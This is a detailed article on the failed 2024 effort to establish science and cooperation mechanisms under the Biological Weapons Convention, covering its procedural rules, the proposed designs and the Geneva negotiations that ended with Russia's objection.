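# The 2024 attempt to create two new bodies under the Biological Weapons Convention

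## The treaty, the Working Group and the rules for taking decisions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. Governments agreed the treaty's text in 1972, it entered into force in 1975, and by the end of 2024 it had 187 members, known as states parties. That December, the chair of a Working Group of these states tried to get two new bodies set up under the treaty before its next main conference in 2027. One would have advised governments on science and technology, and the other would have organised cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology. The attempt ended on the night of 12 December, when Russia objected to holding a special conference to create them.

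Russia's objection was procedural and rested on one paragraph of a decision that the states parties, including Russia, had adopted by consensus two years earlier. The exact wording of that decision therefore matters, as do the rules on who may call a conference and how decisions are taken there.

### A ban without inspectors

Article I of the treaty bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends, and does not list specific germs. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. Its great advantage is that it does not go out of date. The ban covers even pathogens that nobody has yet discovered, as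 Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports on the treaty's meetings, notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The drawback is that the same strain and fermenter can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, so anyone checking compliance has to judge intentions as well as equipment.

The BWC has no inspectors, and its members have no binding duty to admit any. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A BWC member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Otherwise, members rely on yearly declarations to one another. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Third Review Conference* (1992) contains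 the declaration forms they agreed in 1991, which cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine plants.

The same 1991 conference asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically feasible. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's (2023) summary of their final report, the experts judged that some of the measures they had examined would strengthen the treaty. A Special Conference set up an Ad Hoc Group in 1994, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed but collapsed in 2001. Verification has been perhaps the most contentious subject under the treaty ever since.

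Another gap is the review of relevant science. Article XII provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working, and requires it to take new scientific and technological developments into account. These Review Conferences now meet about every five years. Revill and colleagues, who between them had attended several, concluded that states had never really carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science at any of them. No standing scientific body reviews the science between conferences either.

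The closest thing the treaty has to an organisation is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office in Geneva. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, UNODA's Geneva branch began hosting the unit after the 2006 Review Conference to run meetings and support implementation, new memberships and the exchange of declarations. The unit had three staff in 2021, and the 2022 Review Conference added one full-time post for 2023 to 2027, bringing the total to four. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU staff and an intern at that meeting. Voluntary contributions, which the 2022 decisions allow, may pay for the fifth staff member. The unit's mandate also runs only to 2027, when the Tenth Review Conference is due to review it.

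### What the states decided in 2022

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, with 137 delegations. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, described intense debate and late-night meetings. On the last day the conference failed to agree on its Final Declaration, the customary article-by-article statement of how states understand the treaty. It still agreed on a shorter set of decisions by cutting much of the substance and postponing most of what remained. Guthrie (2023), in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections*, called this "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral".

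The conference deferred those questions to the Working Group. The group's mandate is in Part II of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), and diplomats cite the mandate's paragraphs by number when they argue.

Paragraph 8 creates the group, opens it to all states parties and sets its aim: to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to make recommendations that strengthen and institutionalise the treaty. It gives the group seven topics:

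- international cooperation and assistance under Article X, the article on sharing equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state that a violation has endangered;
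- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The list includes verification, the subject over which the protocol talks had broken down, alongside much easier matters such as training and databases. Under paragraph 9, the new group does not replace or alter the mandate of the 1994 Ad Hoc Group, so that negotiating mandate still formally exists.

Under paragraph 11, the Working Group follows the Review Conference's rules of procedure, with the necessary changes, and "will conduct its work by consensus." Consensus here means that a recommendation is adopted only if no state objects, so any one of the 187 states can block it.

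Paragraph 12 gives the group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, sixty in all. The conference "urges" it to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". But nothing in the paragraph ends the mandate if the group misses that date, and the meeting days continue for a year after it.

Paragraph 16 covers what happens to the results. It begins, "At the completion of its work, the Working Group will adopt a report". The group must adopt that report by consensus and submit it to the states parties at the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, "or earlier at a Special Conference if it is requested" under a procedure dating from 1991. The conference that receives the report is to decide on any further action. The 2024 attempt failed over whether the paragraph's opening words rule out a Special Conference on part of the work while the rest continues.

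The two proposed bodies have paragraphs of their own, outside the Working Group's general mandate. In each, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism, an awkward formula that commits states to a direction and stops short of creating anything. Paragraph 18 concerns the cooperation mechanism, which is to support "the full implementation of international cooperation and assistance under Article X". Paragraph 19 concerns the science mechanism, which is "to review and assess scientific and technological developments" and to give states parties relevant advice. Both close with the same sentence: "In order for this mechanism to be established", the Working Group "will make appropriate recommendations". Neither paragraph sets a deadline, a size or a budget, and neither mentions the final report of paragraph 16. (Guthrie's February 2026 report gives the two numbers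 the other way round, with science as 18 and cooperation as 19. The official text has cooperation first.)

The Working Group could not turn its own recommendations into decisions. On the face of the 2022 text, the Meeting of States Parties could not do so either. Under paragraph 5, this three-day annual meeting manages the programme between Review Conferences, including budgets and organisation. A Review Conference can give it a larger task, as the 2016 conference did after failing to agree a work programme, and the 2017 meeting agreed one. The 2022 conference did not delegate the decision on the mechanisms in this way, so anyone who wanted them before 2027 needed a Special Conference.

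### How states call a Special Conference

The 1991 conference wrote the procedure that paragraph 16 refers to three decades before the Working Group existed, and solely for the report of the verification experts. The experts would circulate their report to all states parties. If a majority of states parties wanted a conference to examine it, they would submit a proposal to the depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which hold the treaty's official texts and convene its conferences. Under the 1991 text, "such a conference will be convened" in that case. A preparatory committee would meet first, and the conference would then decide on any further action. States used this procedure for the Special Conference of 1994.

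A majority of the 187 states parties is 94. The depositaries receive the request, but the text gives them no power to refuse it, so Russia, one of the three, has no formal veto.

The threshold of 94 is still higher than it looks, because it counts all parties to the treaty, not just those that attend, so a state that does nothing has the same effect as one that opposes. The 2022 Review Conference drew 137 delegations and the December 2025 annual meeting drew 119, so 94 is more than two-thirds of the attendance at the first and nearly four-fifths at the second. Organisers would have to collect support from states that seldom send anyone to Geneva. They would also have to find the money, since UN financial procedures require funds to be available before a meeting can take place.

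### Whether a Special Conference could vote

Accounts differ on how a Special Conference takes decisions once it opens. Guthrie wrote during the December 2024 negotiations, in CBW Events' *Chair’s proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024), that a simple majority can call a Special Conference but that its outputs "need to be agreed by consensus". That is a fair description of how BWC diplomacy works, but the rules do not require consensus, at least if the conference adopts the treaty's usual ones.

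Those are the rules of the Ninth Review Conference, which carry the document number BWC/CONF.IX/2. They belong to a long and stable series. Rule 28, on decisions, has identical wording in the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* from 1996 and in the rules that the United Nations published after the 2006 Review Conference. Revill and colleagues, writing the year before the 2022 conference, found that the rules had "largely remained unchanged" since states first took them over from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On matters of substance, which would surely include creating a new body, rule 28 works in this order:

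1. Delegates make every effort to reach consensus, and nobody calls a vote until those efforts "have been exhausted".
2. If a vote then looms, the president defers it for 48 hours and spends that time trying to broker general agreement.
3. If the deferral fails, the conference votes. A proposal passes with two-thirds of the representatives present and voting, provided that this majority includes at least half of the participating states plus one, or the next whole number above half.

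The last condition, that a majority of participating states vote in favour, is there because abstentions do not count as votes. Suppose 137 states take part, as in 2022. If all of them vote, a proposal needs 92 in favour. If 57 abstain and the rest vote 60 to 20, the proposal has three-quarters of the votes cast but fails because a majority of the participants is 69. Procedural matters need only a simple majority of those voting. When delegates disagree over whether a matter is procedural or substantive, the president rules, and a majority can overturn the ruling.

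So the rule is consensus if possible and a two-thirds vote if not. The 2022 mandate supports this reading. The states added a second sentence to paragraph 11 requiring consensus in the Working Group, which would have been unnecessary if the borrowed rules already required it. Paragraph 16 requires consensus for the group's report but does not specify how a Special Conference receiving that report should decide.

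The rule would not automatically apply to a Special Conference, because each conference adopts its own rules at the start and the 1991 procedure does not prescribe any for a Special Conference. The same 1991 document does expressly apply rule 28 to consultative meetings under Article V. A preparatory committee would probably recommend the standard rules, but the committees before the 1991 and 2022 Review Conferences both worked by consensus, which could give an objector an early chance to block them. In December 2025 the annual Meeting of States Parties could not adopt BWC/CONF.IX/2 as its rules because one or more states withheld consensus. It is unclear what a Special Conference would do if the same thing happened there.

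Custom also discourages voting. In 2022 the Review Conference lacked consensus on a draft Final Declaration and dropped it rather than vote on it. A government that forced a vote on a new body would break with that custom, and the outvoted opponents would still be members of the treaty, able to block later decisions wherever consensus applies. Guthrie observed in the same December 2024 report that many delegations would hesitate to call a Special Conference without confidence in its outcome. He saw a political need for the Working Group to agree a recommendation first, which a single objection there could block.

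## What the two mechanisms would have done

On 8 December 2024 the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, issued a 23-page document, BWC/WG/5/CRP.1. The CBW Events catalogue of the session's papers lists it as a draft recommendation proposing a Special Conference in 2025. That conference would have adopted two decisions, one creating the science mechanism and the other the cooperation mechanism, each with terms of reference attached.

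Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva describe the main features of this proposal. The closest text for the detailed rules is the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer submitted on 1 October 2025. It has the same basic design, but delegates had argued over the wording for another session by then, so any given figure or clause may not have been in the 2024 proposal.

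### The science mechanism

The December 2024 proposal gave the science mechanism two standing bodies, a Review Group open to every state party and a Reporting Committee of 25 members chosen for their expertise (Guthrie, *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations*, CBW Events, 2024). Delegations thought this plan more mature than the one for cooperation, and the plenary discussed it for little more than an hour on 10 December.

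In the October 2025 draft, each state may nominate one scientist to the Review Group, and the members of both bodies serve as individual experts. Their work follows a yearly cycle:

1. A Review Conference or Special Conference chooses broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within those themes.
2. The Review Group meets for four days, normally within 90 days of the annual meeting, and writes a general review of the topics.
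3. The Reporting Committee holds two three-day meetings, takes the review into account and writes a report with findings and recommendations.
4. Both documents go to the next Meeting of States Parties.

States that asked a question one December would therefore get an answer the following December. Before each Review Conference, the mechanism would also write a broad study of what new science means for the treaty. States had never really carried out such a systematic review.

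The draft asks for advice on both dangerous and useful developments, how countries govern research, and education for scientists. The experts would have no decision-making power. The committee could recommend a temporary group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, for a narrow technical question. Such a group would need funding and a completed written "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless a state objects before a deadline, so one government could probably block it.

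States would pay for the ten days of meetings and the committee members' participation through assessed contributions, the shares of the treaty's costs that each party owes. According to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), the diplomats leading on finance presented cost estimates for both mechanisms in December 2024, but these left out additional posts in the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). Meyer warned that without enough people and money "we will be setting the mechanisms up for failure".

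The October 2025 draft would raise the ISU from four posts to seven. Its annex on the science mechanism assigns three new posts to that mechanism alone, but its general recommendations create three new posts for both mechanisms and several other tasks. The total of seven implies that these are the same three posts. If so, the cooperation mechanism would get no new staff of its own.

### Why two bodies instead of one

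States could have chosen a small board of specialists or a single body open to everyone, but support for both options had declined by August 2024. In CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024), Guthrie wrote that most delegates who stated a preference were by then content with a hybrid that had the parts they wanted, even if it also had parts they were less keen on.

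The hybrid was a diplomatic bargain, but it also has a practical case. A board of 25 would leave at least 162 of the 187 states parties without a national on it, and delegations were already worried about political bias in the choice of members. An open body would avoid that problem, but it could have more than a hundred experts drafting a technical report in four days. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes the combination as a way to balance inclusiveness with substantive technical work.

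The smaller body has a working precedent in the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also has 25 members. They serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. The BWC design adds an open body ahead of the smaller one.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science, engineering and medical academies, had already tested the arrangement in a simulation with the US National Academies. According to UNODA's listing for a later presentation of the results, an online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the open body, and a limited group of experts then met in Trieste, Italy, in late February 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records that the experts in Trieste came from all five UN regional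 groups. They discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence for biosecurity and international cooperation.

The exercise also covered how to select topics, how to assemble a diverse set of experts and how open the process should be. The organisers concluded that a hybrid mechanism was feasible and valuable, and that it could give states independent analysis of new risks. Their conclusion is useful evidence that such a body can handle a broad, fast-moving subject, although they were assessing their own trial. A simulation cannot show whether governments would agree on 25 names, or whether experts would still agree on wording once their governments cared about the result.

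Two of the speakers who presented the trial in Geneva on 11 December 2024, one from Uganda and one from North Macedonia, were also Friends of the Chair for science and technology, the diplomats whom the chair of the negotiations had asked to lead the drafting on that topic.

### The cooperation mechanism

The 2011 Review Conference created the treaty's existing database for matching offers of help with requests. Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025) that a number of delegations consider it underused. Non-aligned states had sought a standing Cooperation Committee even earlier, during the failed protocol talks. Much of the 2024 text came from a paper by the Friends of the Chair for cooperation, diplomats from the Philippines and Canada.

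The proposal combined a Steering Group with a fund for projects. In the October 2025 draft the Steering Group has 20 members from 20 states parties, and a project passes through it as follows:

1. A state party, or several together, submits a proposal with its aims, timetable and the resources it needs.
2. The ISU advises on the design and consults other organisations, so that the fund does not pay for work that somebody else is already financing.
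3. The Steering Group, which meets in Geneva for up to four days a year, selects projects and combines them into one programme. Members whose own country has applied should stay out of the discussion of that request.
4. The Meeting of States Parties, sitting for up to a day as an "Advisory Group", considers the programme as a single package.
5. The recipient carries out the project and files a final report.

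States approve the programme as a whole, so no government can strike out a project it dislikes in a rival's country. But if the meeting works by consensus, as BWC meetings usually do, one objection would hold up every project.

Projects could pay for laboratory training and equipment, disease surveillance, outbreak response or the drafting of national laws against misuse. They would have to comply with the treaty's bans on making biological weapons and on helping anyone else get them.

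Assessed contributions would cover the Steering Group's annual meeting, but contributions to the fund would be voluntary. Under the October 2025 draft, each Review Conference would set a funding target and its president would convene a pledging conference. Governments, companies, foundations and universities could all contribute. A state or international organisation that provided at least 10% of the target would get an observer's seat in the Steering Group, with the right to speak. Private donors and non-governmental organisations would need to provide 20%.

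Guthrie's test of success was whether the mechanism would attract additional money from donor countries. This is a good test because France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Russia all told the December 2024 session about cooperation they were already financing, and a fund that only rerouted such spending would add little.

Recipients would also pay a share. The 2024 proposal included a "cost-share contribution". The October 2025 draft suggests 5% of a project's cost for least developed countries and small island developing states, and 10% for others. Up to half of the contribution may be in kind, such as staff time or laboratory space. On a project costing $200,000, a least developed country would contribute $10,000, at least $5,000 of it in cash.

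Supporters argued that recipients look after projects better when they contribute to them. Several delegations replied that poorer states might not be able to pay and would lose access to the mechanism. The later text only "encourages" contributions and allows for each country's means, but it requires the contribution to arrive before the fund releases any money. It also lets the Steering Group consider cost-sharing when choosing projects, so a state that declined to pay could easily be given low priority.

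Unpaid treaty dues raised the same worry. Guthrie reported that under the December 2024 proposal, applications from a state in arrears for three or more consecutive years would have gone through extra decision-making steps. The milder October 2025 draft says a state's financial commitment to the treaty "may be taken into consideration" in approving projects, and separately suggests that states three years behind could receive a payment plan.

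### The provisional mandates and the place of AI

Meyer wanted both mechanisms to start with provisional mandates. CBW Events' *Fifth Session, first day* (2024) records that, when opening the session on 2 December 2024, he proposed using them to inform the Working Group's other deliberations and said the treaty needed "a forcing mechanism to break the logjam". Three days later, Guthrie described the purpose more narrowly in CBW Events' *Fifth Session, fourth day* (2024), writing that a Special Conference would adopt the mechanisms "in order to promote discussion on compliance and verification".

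That topic was the least developed in the Working Group's mandate. Delegates broadly agreed that the treaty needed some kind of verification but differed on its purpose, which articles it should cover and how to carry it out. Many of these questions are partly scientific. Living organisms reproduce and die, for example, so inspectors cannot account for them by weight as they can for uranium or a chemical precursor. Experts advising on such problems could have given the negotiators a firmer basis for their debate.

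A conference in 2025 would have left about two years before the 2027 Review Conference, enough for perhaps two of the yearly cycles in the later draft. Because the stated purpose was verification, the mechanism was unlikely to begin with a general review of AI and biology.

Supporters of a trial period argued that it would force states to examine how the mechanism was working. In August 2024 some delegates worried that a government could later demand concessions in return for agreeing to the renewal. The October 2025 draft kept a version of the idea by making the science mechanism's mandate subject to renewal at the next Review Conference.

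AI could still have entered the work by several routes. The mechanism's functions in the 2025 draft include covering any scientific development that could pose a significant risk or bring significant benefits to the treaty, though the draft does not name AI among them. States parties would have to agree by consensus to make AI a broad theme. Within a theme, the mechanism may propose specific topics. Its study for the Review Conference could hardly leave AI out.

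A focus on verification would not have excluded it either. UNIDIR reported that, at a side event during the August 2026 session, researchers from two Hamburg universities described an AI model meant to detect when a factory has swapped a bacterial strain for one that makes a harmful agent. The model looks for departures from the strain's expected "fingerprint" and is supposed to do so without exposing the company's confidential process. RAND, a research organisation, presented a graded risk scale for AI tools used in biology, such as protein-design algorithms, intended to flag dangerous tools early without blanket restrictions on research. A standing body could compare such methods and tell governments how far to trust them.

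The broader argument for standing advice is that it would come sooner and reach more countries. Many delegations in 2024 thought five years between Review Conferences was too long to wait when the science moves quickly. The International Science Council (2025) pointed out that the BWC had relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations, and argued for a mechanism that would serve all states parties whatever their scientific resources. Unlike rich countries, poor ones often cannot ask their own laboratories what a new AI model means for weapons control.

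### Who gets the seats

Nobody had found a method everyone trusted for choosing the members of the mechanisms' smaller bodies, the Steering Group and the Reporting Committee. In December 2024 delegations called for a "fair" and "transparent" process, balanced by region and gender and free of political bias.

Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference would agree on the 20 Steering Group members and, after consultations, appoint the 25 scientists from lists that states put forward. The draft calls for relevant qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a code of conduct, which should help protect the experts' independence. But it does not specify what happens if governments cannot agree on the names, and it leaves the terms of office blank for the Steering Group and the Reporting Committee.

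Some states also said that they had no experts in the relevant fields to nominate and might go unheard. Under the 2025 draft, a state without an expert in the Review Group may send an observer and submit written views, and members may attend the group's regular meeting online, which lowers the cost. These provisions do not supply the missing expertise, but training through the cooperation mechanism might eventually do so, and the draft calls for the two mechanisms to coordinate.

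Delegates were still arguing over membership in August 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, they debated how to word the required balance in the science mechanism. Cuba and South Africa supported a reference to gender balance, and the United States wanted to remove all of the disputed wording.

### Whether the experts must agree

By August 2024, delegates emphasized recording minority opinions much more than they had the year before. The October 2025 draft is an attempt to satisfy them while keeping consensus. Under it, both science bodies would adopt their documents "by consensus, including different and any minority views".

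The phrase could mean that the experts need only agree that the report describes their disagreements fairly, so a dissenter gets a paragraph in the report and it goes forward. It could also mean that any member can stop the report by refusing to join the consensus. The second reading would matter most in the Review Group, where every state may have a nominee and the Reporting Committee is waiting for the result.

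On 22 August 2025, delegates discussed what "consensus" meant in the mechanism's reports, after Meyer had shown them a diagram of its reporting powers modelled on the chemical weapons board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). At UNIDIR's event a year later, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies favoured openness about dissent, saying that a report which sets out the disagreement can be legitimate and is often more useful.

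The August 2026 session made progress on reporting schedules, annual reports to states parties and periodic compilations for Review Conferences, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, an article by NTI, a US security non-profit. Those points concern when the mechanism reports and do not settle whether one expert can block a report.

The rules for how the Steering Group would make decisions are similarly ambiguous. The main decision in the October 2025 draft says the group "will conduct its work by consensus", but the group's terms of reference require only "every effort" to reach consensus and apply the Review Conference's rules, which permit a vote.

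### Sanctions and export licences

The hardest dispute was over what the cooperation mechanism should do about countries that refuse to trade. In December 2024 Iran repeated its view that the mechanism should address refusals of export licences and "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. Russia made similar points about sanctions.

Under Article X, states promise "the fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes. Some delegations have long held that sanctions are incompatible with this promise, and that refusing a licence for a peaceful purchase breaches it. Other states reply that the same equipment can be used in a weapons programme. Article III also forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and they see national export controls as the way to comply.

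The preamble of the October 2025 draft accommodates both positions. One paragraph recalls earlier conferences' statements that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for legitimate purposes, and the next recalls their calls for effective export controls. The operative text does not mention sanctions and gives nobody the power to review a refused licence. It allows states to raise "obstacles to international cooperation" in the Advisory Group, so Iran could complain there, but no exporter would have to change its decision.

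Diplomats have looked for a compromise in that forum. In a UN transcript of a Working Group meeting, one diplomat reports "deeply held views" on the mechanism's activities and outlines a proposal to use the Advisory Group to build trust over Article X. A forum requires little of exporting states, so it may not satisfy governments that want a remedy. NTI's article lists transfer controls among the questions still deeply contested at the end of the August 2026 session.

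This dispute also held back the science mechanism, although that mechanism would have no role in trade. Guthrie observed in an August 2025 CBW Events report that political links between the two mechanisms had grown over the years, so states were unlikely to adopt one without the other.

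## How the proposal was negotiated and stopped, August to December 2024

Since states were unlikely to adopt either mechanism without the other, the negotiators had to prepare both at the same time. In August 2024 the science mechanism was well ahead. Its Friends of the Chair, from Belgium, North Macedonia, Panama and Uganda, had circulated a draft in June, with square brackets around some of the wording that delegations still disputed. The Friends of the Chair for the cooperation mechanism circulated their draft only just before the Working Group met.

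### A new chair in August

The group's fourth session ran from 19 to 23 August in Geneva, and 111 states parties took part, according to UNODA. It opened without a chair because Brazil had appointed the previous chair, Flávio Damico, ambassador to Ecuador (Guthrie, *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII*, CBW Events, 2024). Delegates elected by acclamation Damico's successor in Geneva, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, who had previously been ambassador to Israel, according to UNODA. He took over the rest of Damico's term, which left him a little over four months until the end of the year.

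Meyer tried to move quickly from the start. He asked delegates not to spend half a minute of every speech congratulating him, and they applauded. When the debate on assistance to victims of an attack finished early on Wednesday, he opened the debate on science immediately, a day ahead of schedule, noting that states had already paid for the room and the interpreters.

Most of the science debate concerned the proposed mechanism, and about a quarter of it took place in closed meetings. In the cooperation debate, delegations talked more about how poorly they thought states were carrying out Article X than about the design of a mechanism.

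Delegates also disagreed about what they were drafting. Many spoke of adopting a decision to create the science mechanism, while others held that only a Review Conference or a Special Conference could take decisions. Guthrie, reporting for CBW Events, took talk of adopting a decision as shorthand for a longer process, in which the Working Group would agree a text and forward it to the Meeting of States Parties in December, which might then convene a Special Conference. He thought it reasonable to assume that a text with consensus in the Working Group would also get it at the Special Conference, because the same states would sit in both. On that view, the hard part was reaching agreement in the Working Group in December.

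Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, argued for speed. He read out the sentence urging the group to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025, and said the conference had chosen such a strong verb because states had just come through the worst pandemic in a century and shared a sense of urgency. They had also given the two mechanisms separate paragraphs. He therefore wanted an "early harvest", meaning a decision on both mechanisms at a Special Conference in 2025.

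At the end of the session, states adopted by consensus a procedural report, a bare record of the meeting. The Friends of the Chair said they would keep working on both mechanisms through the autumn.

### The early harvest

On 21 and 22 November delegates attended an informal retreat in Montreux that France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had organised to support the chair. Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *The closure of the Fourth Session and preparations for the Fifth* (2024) that very little about the retreat is public apart from Meyer's opening remarks. In them Meyer warned against procrastination and adopted the early harvest as his own plan. The December session would concentrate on draft recommendations for the two mechanisms and send them to a Special Conference in 2025. Both mechanisms would then run provisionally until the 2027 Review Conference.

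The idea was to adopt the parts of the mandate that were nearly ready and keep negotiating the rest. This fitted the group's timetable, which states had adopted by consensus in March 2023 and which set aside days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. Guthrie read that as a clear expectation that the basic details would be settled by the end of 2024. Some delegates also hoped that the 50th anniversary of the BWC and the 100th anniversary of the Geneva Protocol, the earlier treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, would get their governments' attention in 2025.

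The strongest practical reason not to make the mechanisms wait for the full package was the state of the verification talks. One delegate described them to Guthrie in a corridor as "agreement on aspiration". Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, also reported clear signs that the group would not agree on any full package until verification was better developed. Waiting for the package would therefore mean waiting for progress on verification, which negotiators had failed to agree on in 2001. Under Meyer's plan, the science mechanism would start work first and spend its provisional period advising only on verification.

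Some delegations were hesitant. Before the December session opened, Guthrie reported a "maximalist position", under which states would adopt nothing until they had fully agreed on every issue. All but a few delegations broadly agreed on what the treaty needed, but the group works by consensus, so those few could block a decision. Time was also short. The session ended only three weeks after the retreat, Meyer's term ended on 31 December, and the group was unlikely to meet again before August 2025.

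### The first week in December

The fifth session opened on 2 December with more states than in August. UNODA counted 119 states parties, two countries that had signed the treaty without ratifying it and one observer state, along with 34 non-governmental organisations and research institutes. Meyer repeated his proposal that morning and said the feedback so far had been positive. According to Guthrie's record for CBW Events, he also cautioned that if states decided to convene a Special Conference, they had to be sure of having substantive recommendations to put before it and do everything possible to make it succeed.

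In August, Russia had asked for the rules to be followed "stringently" and argued that observers should not address the plenary. At the opening, it questioned whether intergovernmental organisations could present their views officially. After an exchange with Meyer, Russia accepted six such organisations as observers but refused to let the European Union submit its views as official documents. It said that the EU had last done so at the third session, a year earlier, and had criticised Russia.

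For the rest of the week the plenary worked through its scheduled topics in the mornings, while the Friends of the Chair ran informal meetings in the afternoons. These covered cooperation on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and science on Tuesday and Thursday. On Thursday delegates also discussed Meyer's proposal as a whole. At the end of Friday he announced that he would circulate an updated version and a separate compilation of recommendations.

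By then delegations had provisional cost estimates for the mechanisms, but they had not discussed the cost of the conference that would create them. In his report for CBW Events, Guthrie wrote that he thought this cost would be considerable, because a conference on the 1991 pattern would need a preparatory committee, a credentials committee, a drafting committee and a committee of the whole, making it in effect a small Review Conference. States could save some money by reducing the preparatory committee to a brief meeting just before the conference.

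The venue did not help either. Because of renovations, the session met in a temporary hall in the grounds of the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The usual rooms had a cafeteria nearby and many corners where a few delegates could settle a point among themselves, leaving the chair free for harder problems. The temporary hall had far fewer such places. This was a minor factor, but perhaps not a trivial one, since so much depended on private conversations.

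### From a full draft to three paragraphs

Delegations received the updated proposal over the weekend as BWC/WG/5/CRP.1. The letters stand for "conference room paper", a working draft with an official number.

Meyer introduced the draft in plenary on Monday 9 December, saying that the "time for restating positions on the mechanisms is over" and asking for comments in writing. Many delegations were still waiting for their capitals to read it and send instructions. Most speakers on the cooperation mechanism that day supported it, and a majority of the speeches called for prompt adoption, although several delegations still wanted changes. The afternoon plenary stopped early without a stated reason. According to Guthrie's report for CBW Events, many in the room understood that Meyer wanted to meet delegations one at a time to find out what each could not accept.

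These bilateral talks took up much of the next two days, and Meyer left the plenary to his vice-chairs, Camille Petit of France on Tuesday and Irakli Jgenti of Georgia on Wednesday. Tuesday's short debate on the science mechanism had thirteen speeches, with several calls to support the chair's proposal. Guthrie reported for CBW Events that Iran dissented, warning that no part should be final before the whole was settled.

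Wednesday morning's debate showed that a full agreement was still far off. The Friends of the Chair for compliance and verification presented a two-page "food for thought" paper suggesting a "working platform" to develop the subject further. Delegates discussed which of the treaty's articles could be verified at all, and asked whether the platform would operate alongside the Working Group or start only after the 2027 Review Conference. The Friends replied that the idea was still at a very early stage. They also said the Working Group would not be the last body to consider verification, so much of the subject would remain open even if the group completed its mandate.

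No plenary followed that afternoon, and most delegates did not know what to expect. Eventually Meyer appeared and announced a new version of his proposal, which he circulated as a "non-paper", a document with no official status. He gave delegates a short time to read it and then asked for their reactions. At the end he said that a small group would continue working on the text the next morning, but he did not announce publicly who would be in it. Guthrie describes the scene in CBW Events' *Plenary discussions of compliance and verification plus a new proposal draft* (2024).

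The small group met on the morning of Thursday 12 December in place of a plenary. At a brief plenary that afternoon, delegates received replacement wording for three paragraphs of Wednesday's draft and a draft of the session's procedural report. Negotiators were still discussing other paragraphs in the closed talks. They had moved from the whole document to single paragraphs, which is often a good sign. Guthrie described the mood as usual for the last days of a BWC meeting, with some progress towards consensus but no certainty of reaching it.

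### The night of 12 December

Delegates expected the closed consultations to run late into Thursday night, but they stopped abruptly after Russia intervened. *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (CBW Events, 2024) reports that the intervention concerned paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, which covers when the Working Group reports and to whom. The question was whether that paragraph also governs paragraphs 18 and 19, which deal with the two mechanisms. UNODA, without naming Russia, writes that one state party objected to convening a Special Conference before the group had completed all its mandated work. In effect, the mechanisms would have had to wait for everything else in the mandate, including verification.

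The talks were private, and Guthrie warned in his report the next day that details remained "sketchy". He did not say who was in the room, quote Russia's words or describe the three replacement paragraphs. It is also not known how many other disputes remained. Earlier that week delegations were still arguing over seats, cost-sharing and sanctions, and Iran had stated its own reservation two days before. The record supports the claim that Russia's objection ended the negotiation, but does not show that the other states would have reached consensus without it.

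Meyer said the next morning that nobody had anticipated the interpretation. This is plausible if he meant the legal argument that the 2022 text required all the topics to be settled together, which seems to have been new. Everyone in the room knew by then that some governments preferred to settle them together, because Iran had said so in plenary. Guthrie recorded much visible frustration that Russia had raised the argument so late.

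### The last day

On Friday 13 December, Meyer gave a speech that Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, called the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Guthrie reproduced the full speech in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024). Meyer opened by quoting Dostoevsky, "when reason fails, the devil helps". He never named Russia, but spoke of an interpretation that diverged sharply from the assumptions the group had worked from until then.

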